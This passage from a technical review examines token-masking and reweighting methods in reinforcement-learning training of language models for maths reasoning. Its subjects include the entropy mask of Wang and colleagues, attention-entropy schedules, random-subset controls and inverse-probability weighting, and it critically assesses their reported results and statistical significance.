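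TACO and STAPO conflict with Lp-Reg less than they appear to. They weaken the reward for unlikely tokens in correct responses, while Lp-Reg softens the punishment of unlikely tokens in wrong ones, so the methods don't treat any single token in contradictory ways. All three also treat the least likely tokens as noise. When Huang and colleagues removed their filter, entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed. When Liu and colleagues masked unlikely tokens indiscriminately, entropy fell too far. Together, these results favour keeping most unlikely tokens and discarding only a very small fraction of the least likely ones. Advantage Reweighting is harder to reconcile with this evidence because it reduces the weight of all unlikely tokens in both correct and wrong responses, including a token with 20% probability when the alternative has 80%.

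Researchers still disagree about rare tokens at positions where the model is confident. Liu and colleagues regard them as sampling accidents, since the model had a good candidate and happened to miss it. But a "wait" that interrupts a confident mistake has the same values on these measures, and it may be the most valuable token in the response. Huang and colleagues found that "Wait", "But" and "Perhaps" were common among the least probable 1% of sampled tokens at the start of training, alongside stray line breaks and leftover formatting. Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the useful words had a higher average probability throughout training than irrelevant ones such as "cost". Their filter relies on this gap, although they accept that no probability threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

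## Training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues trained models on only the fifth of tokens where the model was most uncertain, discarding the gradients of all the others. Their larger models performed better this way than when trained on every token. Several later methods, including GMTS and Lp-Reg, use this mask as a baseline, so it matters how reliable the original experiments are.

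### Testing whether uncertain positions are forks

The argument starts from the observation that connecting words, such as "however" and "suppose", are typical of uncertain positions. Most tokens partly connect ideas and partly complete a phrase. Because a list of words can't show that the model's choices at uncertain positions matter, Wang and colleagues also interfered with those choices while the model was answering.

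They did this with the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, they used one temperature wherever the entropy exceeded 0.672 nats, the cut-off for the most uncertain fifth, and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1.

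Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the other positions. Raising it worked much better at the uncertain positions than at the others, where it could turn the output into nonsense. A moderate increase at the uncertain positions improved accuracy.

Some of this asymmetry is just arithmetic. Suppose a position gives one token a probability of 99.9% and a rival 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the rival's probability rises to about 3%, so over 10,000 such positions the model makes around 300 slips instead of ten. A 60/40 choice only becomes 55/45. The nonsense therefore shows that the model needs to stay confident at near-certain positions, but not whether training on them is useful. The result for lower temperatures is more informative. Lowering the temperature hardly changes near-certain positions, but at uncertain ones the model picks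 the most likely token more often, and it evidently reasons worse as a result.

### The masked objective

The training method changes only the token weight in DAPO's objective, which becomes a hard mask:

$$w_{i,t} = \mathbb{1}\big[H_{i,t} \ge \tau_\rho\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The threshold $\tau_\rho$ is the entropy that a fraction $\rho$ of the tokens exceed, and the main experiments use $\rho = 0.2$. The entropy comes from the current model, even when an earlier version generated the responses, so the selected tokens can change between updates on the same data.

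Wang and colleagues set the entropy threshold across all the tokens in a batch, or in a micro-batch (one of the smaller pieces a batch is split into for training). The mask always keeps a fifth of those tokens, however far the model's entropy has fallen, but the share it keeps can vary between responses. If two responses have 1,000 tokens each, with 300 above the threshold in one and 100 in the other, the first contributes three times as many tokens to the update, whereas under uniform weighting they would contribute equal numbers. The mask changes the balance between responses as well as within them, giving more weight to those in which the model was most uncertain.

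The objective still divides by the total number of tokens, whereas *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) later describes the method as dividing by the number of kept tokens. When the mask keeps exactly a fifth of the batch, dividing by the number of kept tokens only multiplies the objective by five, and Adam-type optimisers largely cancel a constant factor. The gains therefore probably don't come from the smaller sum.

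### What the runs found

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on DAPO's set of about 17,000 maths problems. The masked and unmasked runs both used DAPO's batch sizes and clipping bounds, with a maximum response length of 20,480 tokens and no extra term to keep entropy up. For the final tests, each model answered every question 16 times at a temperature of 1. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for uniform weighting and then for the masked run.

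| Benchmark | 32B | 14B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 33.3 → 34.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 25.4 → 26.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 91.9 → 94.2 | 89.5 → 91.6 | 77.8 → 77.2 |
| MATH500 | 94.4 → 94.9 | 92.2 → 93.6 | 89.2 → 89.7 |
| Minerva | 45.7 → 45.8 | 42.2 → 43.2 | 39.8 → 40.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.2 → 69.0 | 61.1 → 64.6 | 56.7 → 57.4 |
| Average accuracy | 66.6 → 70.7 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 53.7 → 54.2 |
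| Average response length (tokens) | 5,849 → 7,227 | 4,752 → 7,628 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

The average gains are 4.10 points at 32B, 2.99 at 14B and 0.53 at 8B. Wang and colleagues read this as a scaling trend, with larger models benefiting more. However, most of the trend comes from AIME. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the gains are 1.5 points at 32B, 2.0 at 14B and 0.3 at 8B, so the 32B model no longer leads. (It also had less room to improve on AMC and MATH500, where it already scored above 90%.)

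Wang and colleagues then varied the fraction of tokens kept. The 8B model performed about the same with 10%, 20% or 50%. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all the tokens. So a fifth isn't a special fraction, and they expect that other settings may need a different one.

Reversing the mask, so that the 8B model trained on only the least uncertain 80% of tokens, lowered accuracy well below that of uniform weighting. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that these tokens contribute minimally to reasoning. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the reversed mask in the GMTS experiments, which used a smaller model and a different ranking, kept about three quarters of the usual improvement.

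The bottom 80% is also mixed, combining the near-certain half of all tokens with another 30% whose entropies lie between 0.01 nats and the cut-off. A 90/10 choice has an entropy of 0.33 nats, which puts it in that 30%. Its expected squared gradient length is 0.18, at least 18 times that of a near-certain token. Nearly all the gradient in the bottom 80% therefore comes from moderately uncertain tokens, so results with the reversed mask are very weak evidence about the near-certain half.

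The 32B model, trained only on maths, also did better on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench when the mask kept 10% or 20% of tokens. The accuracy curves fluctuated so much that Wang and colleagues had to smooth them, but they suggest that the benefit extends beyond the training subject.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.1-8B. It answered about 1% of the training problems correctly and often repeated words, so they first trained it to imitate 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems. The masked run scored higher and produced longer responses, but both runs scored so low on AIME that they call the result less convincing than their others.

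### Longer responses, few problems and no random fifth

The masked models write much longer responses. At 14B the average response grew by 2,876 tokens, or 61%, and on AIME 2025 it grew from about 7,100 tokens to 12,100. Longer reasoning at test time often helps on hard problems, so the extra length may explain part of the accuracy gain. Wang and colleagues don't compare the runs at equal lengths. They raised the masked 32B model's AIME 2024 score from 63.5% to 68.1% by continuing its training with a limit of 29,696 tokens, but they didn't do the same for any uniformly weighted model.

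Longer responses can't fully explain the gains in accuracy, because the 8B model's responses grew by 37% with almost no gain, and the 14B model's responses grew more than the 32B model's but its accuracy improved less. I think the mask encourages longer reasoning and only the stronger models make good use of it. Still, longer responses take more compute to generate, and a fair test would allow the uniform run the same amount.

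AIME is also a small test, with 30 problems a year. The gains of 7.71 and 11.04 points at 32B amount to 2.3 and 3.3 problems. Random variation between the 16 answers to each problem is too small to explain these gains, since with 480 answers per model it gives the difference between two models a standard error of at most 3.2 points. Variation between training runs is a more serious source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs in the main text or in the appendix, which contains only visualisations of token entropy.

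*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much runs can differ. It reports three runs of ordinary DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average score of 42.48% ± 1.35 points on two years of AIME and on AMC. If 1.35 is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Compared with that, the 0.53-point difference at 8B is negligible, the 2.99 points at 14B are suggestive, and the 4.10 at 32B are probably real. The estimate comes from another model and a noisier set of benchmarks, so it may well overstate the variation here.

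A larger gap in the design is that every comparison is with training on all tokens. The mask selects uncertain tokens, but it also greatly reduces the number of tokens used in each update and shifts weight between responses, and any of these changes could have helped. Training on a random fifth of tokens would show how much of the gain depends on the selection. The reversed mask can't replace this control because it removes exactly the tokens with the largest gradients. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) includes a random-fifth control, which the next section discusses.

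### The exploration account

Wang and colleagues think the mask works by preserving exploration, meaning that the model keeps trying different lines of reasoning. From early in training until accuracy levelled off, average entropy was higher when 20% of tokens were kept than when 10%, 50% or 100% were. The reversed mask led to much lower entropy. On this account, confident tokens add little to exploration and may hinder it, and small models are too limited to benefit from the extra variety.

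Wang and colleagues connect this to a difference between language and earlier reinforcement learning tasks. Policies for controlling robots or simulated bodies often draw each action from a bell curve of fixed width, so every action is equally uncertain. A pretrained language model is already nearly certain about most tokens and uncertain about only a minority. An incentive that raises entropy everywhere would also make the model less certain about the tokens it already predicts confidently, so they prefer methods that act mainly on the uncertain ones.

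The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 8B model also kept more entropy under the 20% mask and gained almost nothing, so higher entropy alone isn't enough to produce gains. And if training on confident tokens caused the loss of entropy, keeping only 10% of tokens should have preserved at least as much entropy as keeping 20%, but it preserved less. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stricter mask also discards some tokens that are useful for exploration. That may be right, though it makes the account hard to refute. They didn't run a more direct test, which would have been to raise entropy by other means while keeping all the tokens.

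### Where training changes the model

Other support comes from comparing a model before and after training with uniform weights. Wang and colleagues trained the 14B model this way, had it answer questions from all six benchmarks, and computed the entropy at each position in its responses under both the original and the trained model. Of the positions in the top fifth for one, 86.67% were also in the top fifth for the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy also changed most where the original model was uncertain and hardly changed where it was confident. Training apparently keeps most of the same forks and adjusts the choices made there.

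In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) had the base model, Qwen3-14B, write 64 tokens in reply to each of 32 maths prompts, always picking its most likely token. Verma then measured how much 200 steps of training on maths changed the log-probability of each of these 2,048 tokens. The most uncertain tenth of tokens accounted for 70.3% of the total change, and the most uncertain half accounted for 99.8%. The rank correlation between entropy and the size of the change was 0.95. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) likewise finds, for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, that the largest updates fall on a small set of tokens with high entropy and large gradients.

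The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the log-probability of a token that already has a probability of 0.9999 can barely rise. Suppose training widened the gap between the top two logits by 0.1 at every position. The log-probability of the top token would rise by about 0.04 at a 60/40 choice, by 0.001 at a 99/1 choice and by 0.00001 at a 99.99/0.01 choice. The change would correlate almost perfectly with entropy even though training had widened the gap equally everywhere. If entropies were distributed as in Wang and colleagues' sample and each position had only two options, the more uncertain half of positions would account for more than 99% of the total change.

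In the same two-option example, the figure for the top tenth could reach at most about 56%, so the measured 70.3% suggests that training does shift the logits more where the model is uncertain. But real positions have many options, and the sample is small. The run was also an odd one to learn from, because it raised single-attempt accuracy by only 2.1 points on a 30-problem test, and the same checkpoint's AIME score in thinking mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Verma describes the finding as correlational and notes that no run tested it by masking tokens.

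Meng and colleagues provide better evidence that the changes are sparse. They compared the full next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after DAPO and found almost no difference at more than 83% of positions. With a more conservative GRPO recipe, the figure was over 98%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed far more positions in the same base model, so the sparsity isn't simply a by-product of the softmax.

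They also showed that the changed positions matter. They had the original model write responses but used the DAPO-trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. About 280 effective substitutions per response, or 7.8% of its tokens, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 44%, roughly the trained model's level. Putting about 173 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses brought accuracy back down to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a reader.

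However, DAPO also changed the model's predictions at many positions where the original model had been confident. A mask based on the current model's entropy would give those positions no direct updates, at least until updates at other positions had made the model less confident there.

### Why small changes don't imply useless gradients

A gradient computed at one position also changes the probabilities at others, so gradients at confident positions may matter even if training mostly changes uncertain ones. Yang and colleagues showed that gradients from unlikely tokens affect the probabilities of likely ones. The reverse can also happen. For example, a shift in the probabilities at "however" may come partly from gradients at the confident steps that follow it.

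A gradient can also keep a token's probability from changing. If other updates push a confident token's probability down from 0.999 to 0.95, the token's own gradient becomes about fifty times larger, and in a correct response it pushes the probability back up. Comparing the model before and after training would then show no change at that position, even though the probability could have drifted without that gradient.

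Meng and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, although they intended it only as a diagnostic. During DAPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they multiplied each token's advantage by

$$w_t = 1 + s\Big(\sigma(\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ estimates how far the model has moved at that token since it wrote the response, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ favours the tokens that have moved most and a negative one favours those that have moved least. If the location of the change showed where the useful gradients are, the first should help and the second should hurt. In fact both helped, and by almost the same amount. Over three runs each, the average score was 45.05% when they favoured the most changed tokens and 44.92% when they favoured the least changed, compared with 42.48% for uniform weighting.

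These weights track how much the model changes within a batch, not over the whole of training, and the baseline's spread of 1.35 points makes the exact gains uncertain. Still, two opposite weightings gave the same result, which weakens the case for choosing tokens by where the model changes.

### A mask on probability is a different mask

Yang and colleagues found that GRPO did much worse on logic puzzles when they masked high-probability tokens. Most high-probability tokens sit at low-entropy positions, so this seems to contradict the other group's finding that discarding confident tokens improves results.

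The two masks overlap heavily. In their work on the Relative Surprisal Index, Lv and colleagues plotted entropy against the probability of the sampled token for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They found that most tokens have high probability and that the median probability falls steadily as entropy rises. They regard the findings about entropy and probability as complementary, with each measure capturing something the other misses.

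The two masks differ at uncertain positions. In the earlier example of an 80/20 choice between synonyms, the pushes towards the two words still cancel under an entropy mask. A mask on probability with a threshold of, say, 0.5 keeps only the draws of the unlikely word. At an advantage of +1, this leaves an average push on the logits of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ towards the unlikely word and 0.16 away from the likely one. A negative advantage reverses the direction, but in both cases the model gets a systematic push at a position where there is nothing to learn.

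This may explain much of the damage, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Yang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, limited responses to 4,096 tokens and trained on puzzles where a single wrong deduction can ruin the answer. Wang and colleagues started from base models, allowed responses five times as long and saw no real benefit from their mask at 8B, the size closest to Yang and colleagues' models. Neither group ran both masks on the same task, so it remains possible that confident tokens matter more on logic puzzles than in competition mathematics.

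## Random subsets and other controls

The original experiments with the entropy mask had no control that kept the same number of tokens at random. Li, Wu and colleagues ran this control in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on a random 20% of the response tokens. In a first, quicker set of runs on 40% of the training problems, training on the random 20% reached 42.60% accuracy, compared with 43.55% for training on all tokens. The averages over the last five checkpoints were 41.56% and 43.09%.

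Li and colleagues describe this as recovering 97.8% of the full score. The share of the improvement recovered is smaller, because the untrained model already solves some problems. If the untrained model scored 30% on this test, the random fifth would have recovered about 93% of the gain, still far more than a fifth.

The mathematics explains why so little is lost. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of token $t$'s term, $g$ for the average over all $T$ tokens, and $p$ for the fraction kept. The gradient of a random subset equals $g$ on average, and the cosine between the two (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) is roughly

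$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p}\cdot\dfrac{\overline{\|g_t\|^2}}{T\,\|g\|^2}}}.$$

If the gradients of different tokens were orthogonal, the last fraction would be 1, and the gradient from a random fifth of the tokens would have a cosine of 0.45 with the full gradient. If the token gradients align enough to make $\|g\|^2$ ten times larger than in the orthogonal case, the cosine rises to 0.85. The random mask also keeps every response and its advantage. Much of the noise in an update comes from which responses happened to be right, and including more tokens from the same responses does not reduce this noise.

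A random fifth has the same mix of tokens as the whole. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token response with 4,000 highly uncertain tokens, the entropy mask keeps all 4,000, while a random mask keeps about 800 of them along with 3,200 others. Those 800 still supply most of the gradient. The result therefore shows that tokens are redundant, but it doesn't show that all kinds of token are equally useful. Testing this requires masks that favour one kind over another.

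### Where a token's attention goes

The property that Li and colleagues mainly study is attention entropy. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, mixes information from the positions it can see into the current one, using attention weights that add up to one. A layer has several parallel sets of these weights, called heads. Averaging over the heads of one layer gives a weight $a_{t,j}$ from position $t$ to each of the $N_t$ visible positions $j$, and the attention entropy is

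$$H^{\text{attn}}_t = -\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}.$$

The normalized entropy runs from 0, when all the attention goes to one position, to 1, when it is spread evenly. With 1,000 visible positions, attention shared equally among ten of them gives 0.33. Dividing by $\log N_t$ corrects for later tokens having more positions to attend to, which alone can raise their raw entropy.

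Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and attention entropy measures how widely its attention is spread across positions when it produces that token. Over 97,995 response tokens, the correlation between the two was −0.19, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other. Words such as "Wait", "Maybe" and "Since" tended to have high token entropy and low attention entropy, while "Divide" and "minus" often showed the opposite pattern.

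Tokens with low attention entropy often concentrated their attention on a few distant positions, so by the normalised measure they attended slightly further back on average. Li and colleagues call the lowest fifth of tokens in each response by attention entropy "anchors" and the highest fifth "explorers".

### Four masks of equal size

The main comparison used the full training set and more than one run per method. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

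| Tokens used | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 ± 0.89 | 34.24 ± 1.07 | 25.69 ± 1.41 | 71.80 ± 1.31 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 ± 0.96 | 32.83 ± 1.33 | 22.94 ± 1.52 | 70.91 ± 1.13 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy, 20% | 1.84 ± 1.34 | 33.67 ± 0.46 | 27.47 ± 1.52 | 74.41 ± 0.98 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
| Lowest attention entropy, 20% | 5.60 ± 0.77 | 30.47 ± 0.96 | 24.39 ± 0.88 | 66.43 ± 1.04 | 31.72 ± 0.43 |
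| Highest attention entropy, 20% | 4.62 ± 5.96 | 20.18 ± 13.18 | 16.82 ± 4.60 | 46.79 ± 18.80 | 22.10 ± 10.64 |

The all-token row is based on three runs. If the random and token-entropy rows are too, the 0.7-point gap between all tokens and a random fifth has a standard error of about 0.5, and the 0.65-point gap between the token-entropy mask and the random mask has a standard error of about 0.8, so neither gap is distinguishable from chance. On the same assumption, the mask on low attention entropy scores about four standard errors below the random mask. The choice of tokens therefore matters, because some selections are clearly worse than a random one, but choosing the most uncertain tokens was not clearly better than choosing at random.

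Results differed by benchmark in ways the average doesn't show. The token-entropy mask gained 2.6 points on MATH and 1.8 on Minerva, but fell from 5.83% to 1.84% on AIME, or from about 1.7 to 0.6 of its 30 problems. The random mask raised the AIME result to 2.4 problems, though the theory doesn't predict that deleting tokens at random would help on the hardest problems. AIME scores this low probably depend on which one or two problems a model happens to learn, so the drop under the token-entropy mask is weak evidence about hard reasoning in general.

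This comparison doesn't refute the results of Wang and colleagues, who gained only 0.53 points at this model size but much more at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't include a random mask on the larger models. Li and colleagues also use a different set-up, in which they rank tokens within each response instead of across the batch, limit responses to 8,192 tokens and accept an answer only if it matches the reference character for character. Their uniform run scored 5.83% on AIME 2024, while Wang and colleagues' uniform run from the same base model scored 33.3%. A mask that helps a model reason at length may show little benefit in Li and colleagues' set-up.

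Random weights can beat uniform ones. In *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a weighting that ranked each response's tokens at random scored 1 to 4 points above DAPO. If a method beats uniform weighting by two points in such a set-up, its choice of tokens may contribute nothing to the gain.

### Position and near-certain tokens

Several of the other controls did much worse than training on a random 20% of tokens. When the model was trained on only the first 20% of each response, its responses became short and its accuracy stayed near zero. Training on the last 20% worked better, perhaps because those tokens are closest to the answer, but performance remained well below that of training on all tokens and often got worse late in training. Attention entropy therefore reflects more than a token's position in the response.

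Training on the fifth of tokens with the lowest entropy also left accuracy very low on most benchmarks, and response length fell almost to zero. This tests near-certain tokens more directly than the reversed mask of Wang and colleagues, which also kept many moderately uncertain ones. However, Adam-type optimisers rescale small gradients, so a run with only tiny gradients still takes steps of ordinary size in whatever direction those gradients point. The same gradients would have little effect on an update that included the uncertain tokens. The failure therefore shows that the model can't learn from near-certain tokens alone, but not that they are useless or harmful when combined with the rest.

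Another control ranked tokens by the size of their loss. Training on the fifth with the largest losses improved the model gradually, while training on the fifth with the smallest produced almost no improvement. These results are hard to interpret because, under uniform weighting, the losses within a response differ in size only through the importance ratio. The control therefore ranks a response's tokens by how much their probability has risen since the model sampled them, and on the first update from a batch they are all tied.

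Li and colleagues also define random masks that match the selected tokens in type or position, but report no results for them. Such masks would show whether a group of tokens matters because of its attention pattern or because it contains, for example, more formulas.

### Why training on diffuse attention collapsed

Five of the eight runs that used only the tokens with the highest attention entropy collapsed, typically after about 22 steps. In some, responses quickly became very short. In others, response length jumped before the reward fell, or accuracy rose at first and then declined.

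Li and colleagues base their explanation on how each subset's gradient compared with the gradient of all tokens during training. The gradients of random subsets stayed closest to the full gradient throughout. The gradient of tokens with concentrated attention had a cosine of around 0.7 with the full gradient early on, but this later declined. Tokens with diffuse attention had large gradients that were poorly aligned with the full gradient during a middle phase. At a cosine of 0.1, for example, a step of length 1 moves the model only 0.1 in the direction of the full update and 0.995 at right angles to it. Large steps like this could quickly move a model to a point it can't recover from.

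That is plausible, but the measurements don't fully support it. Over the whole of training, the concentrated-attention gradient varied more in direction than the diffuse one, and training on it was stable. Agreement with the full gradient is also a questionable measure of quality, because a subset scores higher the more it resembles uniform weighting. If uniform weighting were wrong, a better subset would also disagree with the full gradient.

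The size of the updates doesn't fully explain the results either, because this mask did badly under both ways of normalizing the loss, while the mask on low attention entropy was stable under both. With this mask, dividing the loss by the number of kept tokens gave large gradient spikes and erratic response lengths. Dividing by the number of all tokens, which makes the loss five times smaller, gave weak learning and often very short responses. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor, so the difference between the two results may come from these runs' cap on the gradient norm, or from chance, since runs with this mask vary a lot.

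The three runs that survived averaged 35.80%, above the 34.39% for all tokens. This isn't a fair score for the method, because it includes or excludes runs based on their results. All eight runs together averaged 22.10%, which implies that the five collapsed runs averaged about 14% overall and practically zero on AIME. The survivors' advantage also comes entirely from AIME, where they scored 12.31% and solved about two more problems than training on all tokens did. The paper's text gives their average on the other three benchmarks as 46.13%, but the scores in its main table average 43.63%, slightly below the 43.91% for all tokens.

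Because collapse shows up early, someone could restart failed runs with little compute and treat the restarts as part of the method. This would be legitimate if the rule for restarting were fixed in advance and tested on new runs. The three runs that did not collapse are a reason to try it, though Li and colleagues treat them only as a sign that tokens with diffuse attention may carry something useful.

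### Soft weights and a reversed schedule

Their own remedy keeps every token and changes the weights gradually. It turns attention entropy into a score $\bar\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, applying an exponential and then stretching the result so that the lowest token in the batch gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The weight on the advantage at training step $s$ is

$$w_t = (1-\bar\alpha_t)(1-r_s) + \bar\alpha_t\, r_s, \qquad r_s = \min(s/80,\,1).$$

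At the start, tokens with concentrated attention have a weight near 1 and those with diffuse attention have a weight near 0. At step 40 every token has a weight of 0.5, so the update is uniform. From step 80 onwards, tokens with the most diffuse attention have a weight of 1 and those with the most concentrated attention have a weight of 0.

The average rose from 34.39% with uniform weighting to 37.40% when the attention entropy came from layer 8, 37.15% from layer 20 and 37.35% from layer 31. The differences between layers are much smaller than the variation between runs, so the choice of layer hardly affects the average. The gain over uniform weighting is better established, since all three reweighted runs with layer 20 (37.70%, 36.28% and 37.47%) scored higher than all three uniform runs (34.40%, 34.85% and 33.92%). The same method raised the average by 3.6 points on both Qwen3-14B-Base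 and Qwen2.5-7B.

Li and colleagues argue that the model needs the stable updates first and can use the volatile ones later. To test this, they reversed the schedule, starting with the diffuse tokens and ending with the concentrated ones. The average still rose to 36.85%, about nine tenths of the original schedule's improvement, though most of that gain should have disappeared if the order were essential. Without AIME, the reversed schedule averaged 47.87%, against 46.28% for the original. The original order did better only on AIME, scoring 9.75% against 3.78%, a difference of about 1.8 problems.

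Fixed weights scored lower, at 34.25% with a constant preference for concentrated attention and 35.76% with a constant preference for diffuse attention. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on changing the weights during training than on which tokens come first. It may not depend on attention entropy at all. Li and colleagues could test this by keeping the same weights and schedule but shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response, but they report no such run.

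### Dividing by the chance of selection

A subset of tokens can also serve a different purpose, which is to approximate the full update more cheaply. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, call their framework for this NAT. Each token has a chance $p_t$ of selection, and training divides the term of each selected token by that chance. If $m_t$ is 1 for a selected token and 0 otherwise, and $L_t$ is the token's term in the objective, the estimate is

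$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{p_t}\,L_t.$$

Since $m_t$ equals 1 with probability $p_t$, the factor $m_t/p_t$ averages 1, so the estimate and its gradient are correct on average. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Survey researchers use it when they sample some groups more heavily than others.

If two tokens have terms 3 and 1, the true sum is 4. One scheme keeps each token with probability 1/2 and doubles the terms it keeps. Another keeps the larger term with probability 3/4 and the smaller with probability 1/4, then divides each kept term by its probability, so each contributes 4. Both schemes keep one token on average.

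| Tokens kept | Equal chances: probability | Equal chances: estimate | Unequal chances: probability | Unequal chances: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 8 | 3/16 | 8 |
| Only the larger term | 1/4 | 6 | 9/16 | 4 |
| Only the smaller term | 1/4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |

The average estimate is 4 under both schemes, but the variance is 10 with equal chances and 6 with unequal ones. Favouring the tokens that contribute most can therefore make a low-compute estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. This would justify using entropy or gradient size to select tokens without claiming that some tokens are better to learn from than others. Sang and colleagues leave this for future work and use only rules that don't depend on the content of the tokens.

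Weighting tokens by the inverse of their selection probability can't correct an entropy mask, because the mask gives four fifths of the tokens zero chance of selection, and no weight can restore a term that never appears. Its expected update therefore differs from the full update, which may help or hurt. A random mask that keeps a fifth of the tokens gives each one a 0.2 chance of selection, so the correction multiplies every kept term by five. Dividing by the number of kept tokens instead of the total has almost the same effect, so the random mask of Li and colleagues is closely related to NAT.

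The correction adds noise. When every token has the same probability $p$ of being kept, the average squared length of each token's contribution grows by a factor of $1/p$, so it doubles at $p = 0.5$ and rises fivefold at $p = 0.2$. The correction also preserves the average only for the raw gradient. Adam and any cap on the gradient's length transform that gradient in ways that don't preserve averages, so the actual changes to the model can still differ systematically from those of full training.

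### Cheaper updates

Masking random tokens saves little computation. To compute the probability of a late token, the model must process all the tokens before it, whether or not they count towards the loss. The late token's gradient also flows back through those earlier positions. On Qwen3-8B, keeping a random half of the tokens in the loss left peak memory and training time the same as with GRPO.

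Sang and colleagues therefore also tried cutting each response at a random point and training on the part before the cut. If the cut is equally likely to fall after any token, token $t$ is kept with probability $(T-t+1)/T$, and its weight is the inverse of that probability. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token has a weight of 1, the middle one about 2 and token 901 a weight of 10. The last token has a weight of 1,000 in the rare cases when it is kept, which adds a lot of noise. In practice they always kept at least the first 100 tokens, but this barely reduces the largest weights.

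Cutting at random points reduced peak memory on Qwen3-8B from 47.7 to 39.2 gigabytes, or 18%, and the time for the training part of each step from 312 to 220 seconds, or 29%. The savings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B were similar, at 18% and 27%. Total step time on Qwen3-8B fell by 36%, but over half of that reduction came from outside the training part, and the method doesn't change how responses are generated, so the 29% is a safer guide to what it saves. If generation takes 70% of the step time, which Sang and colleagues cite as typical, a 29% cut in training time would shorten the whole step by about 9%.

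Training Qwen3-8B on a random half of the tokens or on randomly cut responses hardly changed its accuracy compared with GRPO, over five runs per method. GRPO scored 76.8% on MATH500, 25.7% on AIME 2024 and 20.2% on AIME 2025. Training on a random half of the tokens gave 76.8%, 24.5% and 20.7%, and random cutting gave 76.4%, 23.6% and 20.1%. Always training on the first half of each response lowered the scores to 63.3%, 19.0% and 15.9%. Comparing the two cutting methods is a good test of the correction, because both used about half the tokens but only random cutting, which could include late tokens, kept its accuracy.

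The claim of equal performance has much weaker support on Qwen2.5-Math-7B than on the other model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25.9% with GRPO to 19.0% with random tokens and 17.0% with random cutting. Sang and colleagues count these as on par with GRPO because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. The 8.9-point drop under random cutting is two to three standard errors, depending on how they calculated the intervals. On MATH500, however, random cutting scored six points higher than GRPO.

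NAT succeeds if it reduces compute while keeping accuracy the same. The entropy mask of Wang and colleagues has to raise accuracy to succeed, because computing the entropies requires a full pass over every token, which leaves almost no compute savings. A good result for random subsets supports using them to reduce training compute, but not the idea that the discarded tokens were impairing learning.

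### What a fair test needs

Testing a token mask requires, at minimum, comparing it with a random mask that keeps the same number of tokens in each response. If only the totals across the batch match, a batch-wide entropy threshold still shifts weight between responses in a way the random mask does not. For continuous weights, the equivalent control is to shuffle the weights within each response.

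The mask under test and the random mask also need the same denominator, because the training runs with diffuse attention behaved differently under the two denominator rules. Training under both rules, as Li and colleagues did for their two attention masks, shows whether a result depends on the denominator.

Most published comparisons don't account enough for variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues trained DAPO three times on Qwen3-8B-Base, changing only the order of the training problems, and its score on MATH500 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points. That is unusually large, but it shows that one run of a baseline can be far from typical. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that reported gains in this field are sensitive to test settings as well as seeds. When Lv and colleagues reran the entropy mask for their work on the Relative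 Surprisal Index, it scored 0.5 and 0.7 points below GRPO on their two smaller Qwen2.5 models and 0.8 points above it on the 7-billion-parameter one. The main comparison used one seed per model and no random mask, so it can't show whether the entropy mask fails on small models or makes no difference at any of these sizes.

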